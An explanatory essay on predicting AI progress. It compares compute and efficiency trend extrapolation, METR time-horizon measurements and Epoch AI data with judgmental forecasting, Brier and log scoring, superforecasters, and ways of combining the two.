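# Combining Computing Trend Data with Judgmental Forecasting to Predict AI Progress

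## How trend lines and judgmental forecasts work

People who try to predict AI progress mostly use one of two methods. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements, such as the amount of computing used to build new AI systems, and extends it into the future. In judgmental forecasting, people assign probabilities to precisely defined outcomes, and their forecasts are scored once the outcomes are known. The best-known trend lines come from a few research groups, including Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models and chips, and METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Judgmental forecasting grew out of the study of political forecasting, especially the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock, and continues in tournaments where many people forecast the same questions. Trend researchers and judgmental forecasters have had surprisingly little contact with each other.

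### What trend analysts measure

A developer trains an AI model by repeatedly running a large amount of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. This process is all arithmetic, so an outsider can count the operations. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (an addition or a multiplication), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

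OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made this number famous, and its appendix shows how to calculate it. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image, and each step counts as two operations. Training triples that, because the calculation runs backward through the network as well as forward. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them, the total is a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. A second method estimates the total from the hardware. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five and a half days, which also gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their theoretical speed. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, but an error of that size matters little for a quantity that grew more than 300,000-fold.

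That 300,000-fold rise took place between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from late 2017, and corresponds to a doubling time of 3.4 months. If compute had doubled every two years, it would have risen sevenfold. Most of the difference came from researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

The 3.4-month doubling time did not last. Someone who extended the trend from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to July 2025, 93 months or about 27 doublings later, would have predicted a training run of roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released that month, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and listed it as the largest known run. The prediction would have been too high by a factor of tens of thousands. Training compute had kept growing fast, but a modest error in a doubling time compounds over eight years. OpenAI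 had warned that cost would eventually limit the trend.

Training compute depends partly on price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys. The original model for trend series of this kind is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate, usually given as every two years. OpenAI's 2020 post *AI and efficiency* cites 64 transistors on a circuit in 1965 and 8.5 billion in an iPhone 11, which went on sale in 2019. That is 27 doublings in 54 years, or one every two years. Trend analysts often use "Moore's law" more loosely for a two-year doubling in FLOP per dollar, which is a different quantity and has not always grown at the same pace.

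The same post is the main early source for algorithmic efficiency, which means how little computing a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked how much compute it took each year to train a network that matched AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The amount fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Better methods contributed more than better chips, since Moore's law would have cut the cost of training by a factor of 11 over the same years.

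It is unclear how far the 16-month figure generalizes. It rests on few data points from few tasks, and OpenAI found faster gains over shorter periods on other tasks. Reaching one level of performance in English-to-French translation took 61 times less compute after three years, and reaching one level of play at Go took eight times less after one year. Efficiency also can't measure progress when a new method makes possible what no affordable amount of computing could do before, because it compares the compute a task needs now with the compute it needed earlier.

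### Multiplying the trends

The three measurements fit together in one formula. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, much as economists adjust dollars for inflation:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two terms multiply to give training compute. The third converts it into the amount that a developer with the old methods would have needed for the same result. Because the terms multiply, so do their growth factors. Doubling times combine less obviously. A quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in time t, and multiplying powers of two means adding their exponents, so

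1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃

Suppose that spending on the largest training runs doubles every 8 months, FLOP per dollar every 24 months, and algorithmic efficiency every 12 months. If T is the doubling time of effective compute in months, then 1/T = 3/24 + 1/24 + 2/24 = 6/24, so effective compute doubles every 4 months. Equivalently, in a year spending grows 2.83-fold, FLOP per dollar 1.41-fold, and efficiency 2-fold, which multiply to 8, or three doublings. Faster trends contribute more to the sum. If FLOP per dollar, the slowest of the three, stopped improving, the doubling time would lengthen only from 4 months to 4.8.

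Actual rates are of the same order. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of November 2026, gives these:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

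Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in chip performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. The match is a little lucky, because the series cover different years and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the compute figure runs from fourfold to sixfold. Growth rates also change over time. The series in the chip-sales row grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Price-performance moves in jumps. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

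The table has no row for algorithmic efficiency, which is the hardest of the three terms to estimate. When Epoch AI first announced the dashboard, it judged that better algorithms and growing training compute had contributed comparable amounts to performance. If that is roughly right, a forecast that tracks only chips and spending leaves out about half of what drives progress.

### From computing power to ability

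Effective compute is an input, so researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which they score and compare systems. The scores are easy to understand but hard to extrapolate. They cannot pass 100 percent, so a straight upward trend cannot continue indefinitely, and developers often reach the top within a couple of years. One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale with no ceiling, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year.

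METR took another route and measured ability in units of human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one second to 30 hours of work for a skilled person. They timed professionals on most of them, in more than 800 attempts, and ran AI models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks. For each model they then fitted a curve:

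probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of success. If β is 1, the model succeeds at 20 percent of tasks four times as long as its horizon and 80 percent of tasks a quarter as long. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent.

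The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over the whole period it doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work by itself. Models usually finish much sooner than people do. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are meant to be those of a capable newcomer to the project, so an employee who knows the code would often be quicker.

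The growth rate in METR's time horizon trend seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

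The choice of years matters even more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, left the doubling time for the whole period at about 196 days but cut the figure for 2023 onward from 165 days to 131. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes six and a half doublings. AI would reach that one-month horizon at the end of 2028 if each doubling took 207 days, or in August 2027 if each took 131. The data cannot settle which rate will hold, and METR has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite contains too few tasks that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

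### Questions, probabilities and scores

A judgmental forecast begins with a question precise enough that two people with opposing views would settle it the same way. "Will AI agents be able to do long tasks soon?" is too vague. "Will METR report a 50 percent time horizon of at least 100 hours for any AI model by 31 December 2027?" is better but still ambiguous. METR skips some models and can publish long after a release, so the writer has to specify whether the deadline applies to the model's release or to the measurement. METR also changed its task suite in January 2026 and corrected an analysis error in March, so the writer has to specify which version counts. Forecasters call the final ruling the question's resolution, and the written rules for deciding it the resolution criteria.

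A forecast for a yes-or-no question is one probability, while a forecast for a quantity is a distribution, which people usually give as a few percentiles. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she set her median at 24 hours because recent growth might be faster than the long-run rate. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40, so she gave a 60 percent chance to the range between them. Seven weeks later a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

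One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are good, but calibration can be checked over many questions. About 70 percent of the events to which a forecaster gave a 70 percent probability should happen, and about 60 percent of measured quantities should fall between the forecaster's 20th and 80th percentiles. Calibration is necessary and fairly easy to achieve, but it doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30 percent of days can predict a 30 percent chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

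Scoring rules reward calibration and informativeness together. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. (The original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every number, so some published scores run from 0 to 2.) The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

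log score = ln(probability of the actual outcome)

For the log score, higher is better, and zero is perfect. The same 70 percent forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The log score penalizes extreme errors more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 1 percent to an event that then occurs gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of −4.6. If they had given it 0 percent, their log score would be minus infinity. For a distribution over a quantity, the log score uses the probability density at the true value.

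Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes the probability is q and states p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so exaggerating or hedging a forecast raises the expected score.

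Brier scoring also gives tournaments a reason to rely on aggregate forecasts, such as the median or mean of everyone's answers. If one person gives an event a 90 percent chance, another gives it 50 percent, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The mean forecast, 70 percent, gets a better score of 0.09. Because the penalty is squared, the mean forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual scores. It may well score worse than the best individual, but nobody knows in advance who that will be. More elaborate pooling methods are designed to improve on the simple mean.

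### Tetlock's superforecasters

Some people are reliably better forecasters than others. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics and economics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. They answered questions an intelligence analyst might face, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. Most questions resolved within a year. At the end of each season the project ranked its volunteers by Brier score, named the top 2 percent "superforecasters", and grouped them into teams. Most superforecasters stayed well ahead the next season instead of dropping back toward the average, as they would have if their success had been luck. Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe these results in their book *Superforecasting*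 (2015).

That record is impressive but narrower than the name suggests. It covers generalists answering short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. It does not show that the same people can foresee a fast-changing technology, and it offers little evidence about forecasts of events ten or twenty years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the research organisation RAND, drafted by language models under human direction. It reports the same weakness in forecasts of human-level AI, where too few forecasts have resolved to check anyone's calibration.

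Danny Hernandez, who worked on both of OpenAI's trend analyses, had earlier trained people in calibration. In the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he called extending a line one of the most reliable ways to forecast, provided one has "some kind of intuition for what would stop the curve". He thought most people would accept a line more readily than a panel of superforecasters, though he found such a panel persuasive himself. Arden Koehler answered that superforecasters would be extremely excited to have the line. In principle, a forecaster can easily combine the two methods by starting from the line and estimating the probability that it will bend. The remaining questions are how to do this in practice and whether the result predicts AI progress better than either method alone.

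## Why trend analysts and forecasters work apart

Researchers who study how fast AI will improve mostly either measure AI systems or ask people for predictions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two fields. Computer scientists in AI benchmarking build tests that track what systems can do, while researchers in capability forecasting collect predictions. The paper lists three benchmarking projects and two forecasting projects, with no overlap. Tetlock is one of its authors, so it describes the division from the forecasting side.

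There are more personal accounts than studies of why trend analysts and forecasters work apart. The fullest explanations come from Danny Hernandez, who moved from forecasting to trend research, and Nuño Sempere, who belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Both draw on their own work, and some of their reasons are more convincing than others.

### Scientific norms and scarce experts

In his 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez said that people often talk past each other about AI because some discuss what it might do and others only what it can do now. Many in the second group dislike forecasting because they see it as speculative and therefore unscientific, since scientists are supposed to engage with existing evidence. Forecasters have to use a lot of weak evidence, such as a loose historical parallel, that a scientist might reasonably leave out of a paper.

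This fits Hernandez's remark that people accept an extended trend line more readily than a panel of superforecasters. A researcher can publish a trend as a measurement and leave the extrapolation to readers. But the norm against speculation can't be very strong, because thousands of AI researchers answered a 2023 survey about when machines will outperform people. Sarma and colleagues rely on that survey as a main source of expert opinion. Perhaps researchers object less to making forecasts than to treating them as findings.

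According to Hernandez, another reason is that forecasters need experts' time and rarely get it. The best experts are busy, and he thought AI experts were especially hard to reach. A forecaster has to know enough to ask questions that an expert would enjoy thinking about. Hernandez began forecasting AI progress while consulting for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, then moved to OpenAI because he thought an AI lab was the best place to do it. If others reason the same way, the forecasters who know most about AI will end up at AI companies.

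Access has probably improved since 2020, at least for large research projects. Karger and colleagues recruited staff from the companies that build the leading AI models for a survey. But a survey doesn't replace the long conversations Hernandez wanted, and an amateur in a forecasting tournament can't arrange a survey like that or those conversations.

Even when the two groups meet, it isn't obvious which should defer to the other. AI researchers usually have no forecasting record, and superforecasters lack the researchers' knowledge of AI. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other in forecasts of human-level AI. Months of structured debate have not brought the two groups to agreement about AI risk.

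### What tournaments reward

Nuño Sempere's 2023 essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* blames the way tournaments work. The scoring rule on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, encouraged people to answer many questions, so they spent little time on each. Most platforms pay forecasters nothing, and Sempere thought even the well-funded ones paid badly. Forecasting therefore stays a hobby, and skilled people drop out when their careers advance and their time becomes more expensive. Hobbyists have little reason to spend a month learning how chip factories work to improve one answer.

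Scoring can also discourage cooperation. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, forecasters have no reason to tell rivals what they know, and someone who finds a good dataset on chip prices loses an advantage by sharing it. Sempere suggests putting forecasters in teams, as Tetlock's project did, or using scoring rules that reward collaboration. He doesn't measure how long people spend on a question or how much information they withhold, but he knows the platforms well, and the incentives he describes are easy to see in their rules.

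Long-range questions also give forecasters little chance to learn. People improve at forecasting by making a prediction, seeing the result and adjusting, but a question about 2040 allows only one such cycle in more than a decade. Some forecasters practise on past events whose outcomes they don't know, which Sempere considers an imperfect shortcut. He cites a little evidence that long-range forecasts can be accurate, from a study in which experts predicted slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07. But low scores are easier to get when things rarely change, and AI changes quickly.

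Sempere worries that forecasters learn the wrong lessons from short-term questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for a question that closes in three months but may be bad for one that closes in ten years. Forecasters may not know they have learned this lesson, because people can have an intuition that works without knowing where it came from.

He illustrates the problem with a catastrophe that has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and the Brier score shows how long a bad forecaster could stay ahead. Suppose one forecaster says 2 percent every year and another says zero. In a quiet year they score 0.0004 and 0, so the second forecaster is slightly better. In the year of the catastrophe they score 0.9604 and 1, and the first forecaster gains 0.0396, enough to make up for 99 quiet years. But there is an 82 percent chance that the first ten years are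 all quiet, and it is more likely than not that the first 34 are. A tournament that picked its best forecasters after ten years would probably pick the wrong one. (The logarithmic score would give the same ranking until the catastrophe.)

The evidence is mixed on whether forecasters habitually expect slow change. An Open Philanthropy analysis of one AI tournament found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated progress on compute. Such a habit should have made them underestimate both. Sarma and colleagues also describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. That looks more like a lack of knowledge about AI than a habit common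 to all forecasters. Sempere himself notes that Samotsvety expected more change from AI than the forecasters in another group's tournament did.

Sempere's last complaint is that both the FLOP and the dollars in FLOP per dollar are hard to define, even though the measure looks ideal for both groups because analysts already chart it. In his example, the AI company Inflection raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays it back to them for chips and data centres, so it is hard to say what the computing cost. The number of FLOP depends on whether the chip works with 64-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two.

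I think this difficulty separates the two groups more than Sempere suggests.

An analyst can choose a convention for counting operations and state it, because counting every operation twice doubles the whole series but leaves its growth rate unchanged. A forecaster can't choose one if their score depends on whether a number passes a threshold by a certain date, because the convention can change the result. Question writers can pick a different measure, as Metaculus once did when it asked about graphics benchmark points per dollar, but the forecast then covers a different quantity from the analysts' series.

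### What forecasters could add

The most basic contribution would be calibration. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. When the answer was a number, he asked for a 90 percent confidence interval, a range the reader thought had a 90 percent chance of containing the answer. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming competition.

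Carlini (2025) published the responses before any of the answers were known, and he could already show that people were overconfident. On the programming question, at least half of the readers' 90 percent ranges were going to miss whatever the result was, when only about a tenth should have. Well-calibrated people sometimes miss the same question together, but Carlini saw this overconfidence throughout the survey. Some readers were 90 percent sure that the most valuable AI lab would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. They could have given a much wider range, and one person answered $2 billion to $20 trillion.

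Carlini's exercise shows that an interest in AI is not enough to make someone calibrated. It doesn't show that professional trend analysts are equally overconfident, because his readers were volunteers with no score at stake. Hernandez thought that two or three hours of guessing and checking would calibrate most people. While working at the video-streaming company Twitch, he wrote a training exercise based on the company's past figures. About 100 of roughly 1,000 employees took it within a day, and 97 percent said they would recommend it to a colleague, though that doesn't measure how well they forecast afterwards.

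Trend analysts do report uncertainty, but often about the past or present rather than the future. Epoch AI's interval of fourfold to sixfold for yearly compute growth describes how fast compute has grown, not the probability that growth will continue at that rate until 2030. Similarly, the statistical model that Epoch AI adopted for its capabilities index in November 2026 gives better estimates of how capable existing models are, not the probability of future progress. Even Hernandez could be vague about the future. In Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), he called it a safe bet that Moore's law and algorithmic progress would keep their pace for "maybe ten or 20 years". Nobody could score that prediction, because it lacked the rate, date and probability that a tournament would have required.

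Forecasters could also estimate the odds that a trend has changed. When Anthropic's Mythos model appeared to beat the trend on Epoch AI's index, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations. Anthropic had been behind on the index and might simply have caught up. It might have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring later progress forward but could not be repeated every time. AI systems might have learned general skills that would keep speeding up their progress on long tasks. Or Anthropic's researchers might have become three times as productive by using AI, which Todd doubted. The old trend would return under the first two explanations but not under the last two. A single data point is consistent with all four, so anyone who needs a forecast has to judge how likely each one is.

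Some important events don't appear in any data series until they happen. Sarma and colleagues list several that could bring a long slowdown, including tighter credit, public backlash and government intervention. In a smaller example, Carlini expected more readers to include zero in their ranges on a question about self-driving cars, because an accident might lead governments to ban the cars. He thought such a ban was unlikely but probably had more than a 5 percent chance, enough to affect a 90 percent range. Tetlock's superforecasters made their reputation on questions about governments, so their record is most relevant to this part of AI forecasting.

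### What trend analysts could add

Some readers who answered Carlini's survey also forecast without current data. Their ranges for the programming competition ended below the median human contestant, but Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 model could already beat the median contestant in some competitions when he wrote the question. Many readers also expected AI to stay too expensive. DeepSeek's V3 model already cost about $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text), and Carlini thought any range that left out $1 would probably be wrong. An up-to-date chart would have helped these readers more than better judgment.

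Judgmental forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened before or how fast it has changed, and adjust from there. Sempere wanted someone to collect such figures for AI systematically, including the price of computing, the compute needed to reach a given performance, and the number of organisations with large training runs. He praised Epoch AI's work on this but wanted regular pipelines that would also generate tournament questions five years in advance.

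Sempere's own group needed computing trend data just to write a question. It defined a "leading lab" as any lab that in the past two years had carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever. This definition lets new companies qualify, which a list of names would not, but applying it requires a current estimate of the largest run. Sempere was unsure that such estimates would remain available.

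Trend analysts can also explain what keeps a trend going and what might stop it. Epoch AI studied whether training compute can keep growing through 2030 and estimated that chip factories could support a run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. If training runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, the largest will need about 1.6 × 10^30 in July 2030, which is above the central estimate but within the range. The growth rate alone gives a forecaster no reason to expect a change in 2030, but with the chip estimate the forecaster can see that the trend may run into a limit at about that time, and can look for news about new factories. For the same reason, Hernandez wanted people who had built chips to help forecast hardware, though in 2020 he had not met any who worked in policy.

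### Where trend data fall short

Forecasters with better access to trend data would still face serious gaps in it. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works well only for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. If every system scores close to zero on a task, there is no useful trend to extend, and a straight line might put success decades or centuries away. Erdil's best example is computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which omits programming, mathematics, image generation, reading comprehension and question answering. Someone who extrapolated progress on the tasks in the table would have missed most of what mattered in 2025.

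The same mistake can make an economic forecast too low. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction, language models could affect 20 percent of tasks, companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of those, and automation would cut their cost by 15 percent. Companies would therefore automate 4.6 percent of all tasks. A 15 percent cost reduction raises productivity on those tasks by 17.6 percent, so the total gain is about 0.8 percent. Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for improved versions of current language models, but it leaves out every task that AI will learn to do later, and he expects those tasks to account for most of the gains.

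For those tasks, Erdil starts from the human brain instead. He estimates that it runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second. A person reaches the age of 30 after about 10^9 seconds, so 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. The largest AI training runs had passed that by about 2023. On this view, AI developers lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced that algorithm using, by Erdil's estimate, at most 10^45 FLOP.

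Erdil then estimates that people have already used somewhere from 10^26 to 10^30 units of compute, and assumes that the amount needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall within each power of ten between there and 10^45. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a 16 to 20 percent chance of success. He rounds to 20 and halves it to allow for errors in the model, leaving a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

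Most of this result comes from the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely. Someone who thought the algorithm was easy to find could get a much higher number from the same measurements. So Erdil's alternative to extrapolation is partly a judgmental forecast, but one on which forecasters get almost no feedback before the question is settled.

Extrapolation is also less reliable for single benchmarks than for averages. Hernandez told Clearer Thinking that a graph of many benchmarks together is "beautiful and straight" while individual ones are noisy. Tournament organizers prefer questions about one published score because they are easy to settle, but these are often the questions on which trend analysts can help forecasters least.

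Some trend data are wrong because AI companies rarely say how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic clarified that this total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter noted in reply that because the statement covers only most of the models, the largest ones could have used more.

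Willison (2025) reproduced an earlier correction of this kind, in a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted about an article. The company said that its Sonnet 3.7 model did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

How much these errors matter depends on whether they change over time. If estimates were always three times too high, the growth rate would still be right. But suppose they were accurate at first and three times too high two years later. If compute then appeared to grow fivefold a year, or 25-fold over the two years, it would really have grown about 8.3-fold, or 2.9-fold a year. The doubling time would be nearly eight months instead of 5.2. Analysts would also underestimate algorithmic efficiency, because they would attribute to extra compute some gains that came from better methods. Kaplan's statement covers one company,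 so it can't show how far the industry-wide trend is off.

Even a correct total of training compute can mislead. Epoch AI estimated that the training that taught OpenAI's o1 to reason used less than 10 percent as much compute as the initial training of GPT-4o, yet it improved performance a great deal. Adding the two together hides how much more the reasoning training achieved per FLOP. Epoch AI is also open about how uncertain some of its figures are. It warns in a note at the top of *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that its estimates of each developer's compute are more tentative than its usual data.

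Companies have started to publish more data. In November 2026 OpenAI released a history of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. He says this loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how the company divides its compute between different uses. Forecasters could use these figures directly, but they still depend on what companies choose to release.

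### People who have worked on both sides

Hernandez is the clearest exception to this separation. He ran calibration training at Twitch, helped Open Philanthropy's staff make their first forecasts, and then measured compute and efficiency at OpenAI. He later worked at Anthropic. His career shows that the skills are compatible, but it also supports part of his own explanation, because he had to join an AI company to get the access he wanted.

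Other links are between organisations. Epoch AI worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse a survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. The AI Futures Project also builds models to predict when AI will reach various milestones. Eli Lifland, one of its researchers, wrote a 2025 timelines forecast with Nikola Jurkovic and FutureSearch, a forecasting company. So by 2025, some of the same people were both extending trends and collecting judgments.

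These examples suggest that the problem lies more in institutions than in people. Tournaments reward forecasters for quick answers to questions that can be clearly resolved, while trend researchers get credit for datasets and charts, so neither group has much reason to do the other's work. Sarma and colleagues recommend that funders pay for both by expanding Epoch AI's data collection and running frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, recording which kinds of forecasters do best.

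Working apart has not necessarily led trend analysts and forecasters to different conclusions. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and found more disagreement within each group than between groups. The median member of every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. This suggests that a person's field is a poor guide to what they expect from AI, though the evidence is indirect because the survey was about economic effects and had no separate group of trend analysts.

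## Ways to combine a trend with human judgment

Forecasting methods are either statistical or judgmental. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) classes trend extrapolation as statistical and classes expert surveys, prediction markets and forecasting tournaments as judgmental. Its best example of extrapolation is from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The line reached the level of world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the year a program beat him.

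Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked experts to rate 29 methods of predicting AI progress on a scale from 1 to 5. Hybrid methods, which use both statistics and judgment, got the highest average rating for importance, 4.52, compared with 4.07 for extrapolation and 2.99 for forecasting tournaments. But only six people rated the importance of hybrid methods, and the experts thought them slightly less feasible than the average method.

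A "hybrid" forecast can combine a trend with human judgment in at least five ways, and the choice affects the forecast. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year, and someone wants to know the chance that it will more than quadruple in the next two years. Growth is easiest to count in doublings (its base-2 logarithm), so that fourfold growth is 2 and no growth is 0. A trend model predicts 2 doublings, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.7. A panel of forecasters expects 1 doubling, with a standard deviation of 1.

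Fourfold growth is the midpoint of the model's distribution and one standard deviation above the panel's midpoint, so the chance of exceeding it is 50 percent under the model and 16 percent under the panel's forecast. The two forecasts differ by a larger factor on the chance that the quantity will shrink, which is 0.2 percent for the model and 16 percent for the panel.

### Showing forecasters the trend

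The simplest method is to give the panel the trend as a base rate. An analyst fits a curve to the data, extends it to the question's date, and shows how far similar extrapolations have missed. Each forecaster considers this and anything the curve leaves out, then gives a probability. The organizer aggregates the answers as in any other tournament.

No formula sets the trend's weight. If the panel in the example moves its forecast halfway toward the trend, to 1.5 doublings, and stays as uncertain as before, the probability it gives to more than fourfold growth rises from 16 to 31 percent. Another panel might keep its original forecast or adopt the model's.

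This method therefore assumes that forecasters can tell how much to trust a trend line. It works badly if they ignore the trend, but also if they simply copy it. Averaging forecasts partly cancels people's separate errors, but not an error they all took from the same chart.

Showing experts a trend is worth trying because it may make their forecasts less pessimistic. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, suggest that experts underestimate how much a technology will improve because people are bad at foreseeing changes that accumulate. They propose showing experts how time and experience might relate to progress, including nonlinear relationships. They present this as a subject for research, and experts may stay pessimistic even after seeing the curve.

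### Using forecasts as inputs to a model

Forecasters can also supply one part of a calculation instead of the final answer. The analyst splits the quantity into parts. For example, effective compute is spending times FLOP per dollar times algorithmic efficiency. The analyst extrapolates the parts that have a steady record and asks the forecasters for a distribution for each of the others, such as how much the largest companies will be willing to spend. A computer then draws a value for each part, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to build a distribution for the result. Two AI timeline models use superforecasters' forecasts of compute as inputs.

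This approach is attractive because people answer questions they know something about, and a computer does the compounding. Trancik and colleagues give the example of carbon capture. Scientists who study adsorption, in which a material holds gas on its surface, can estimate how much energy a capture system will waste. They have no special knowledge of what the whole plant will cost, but an engineering model can calculate that from their estimate.

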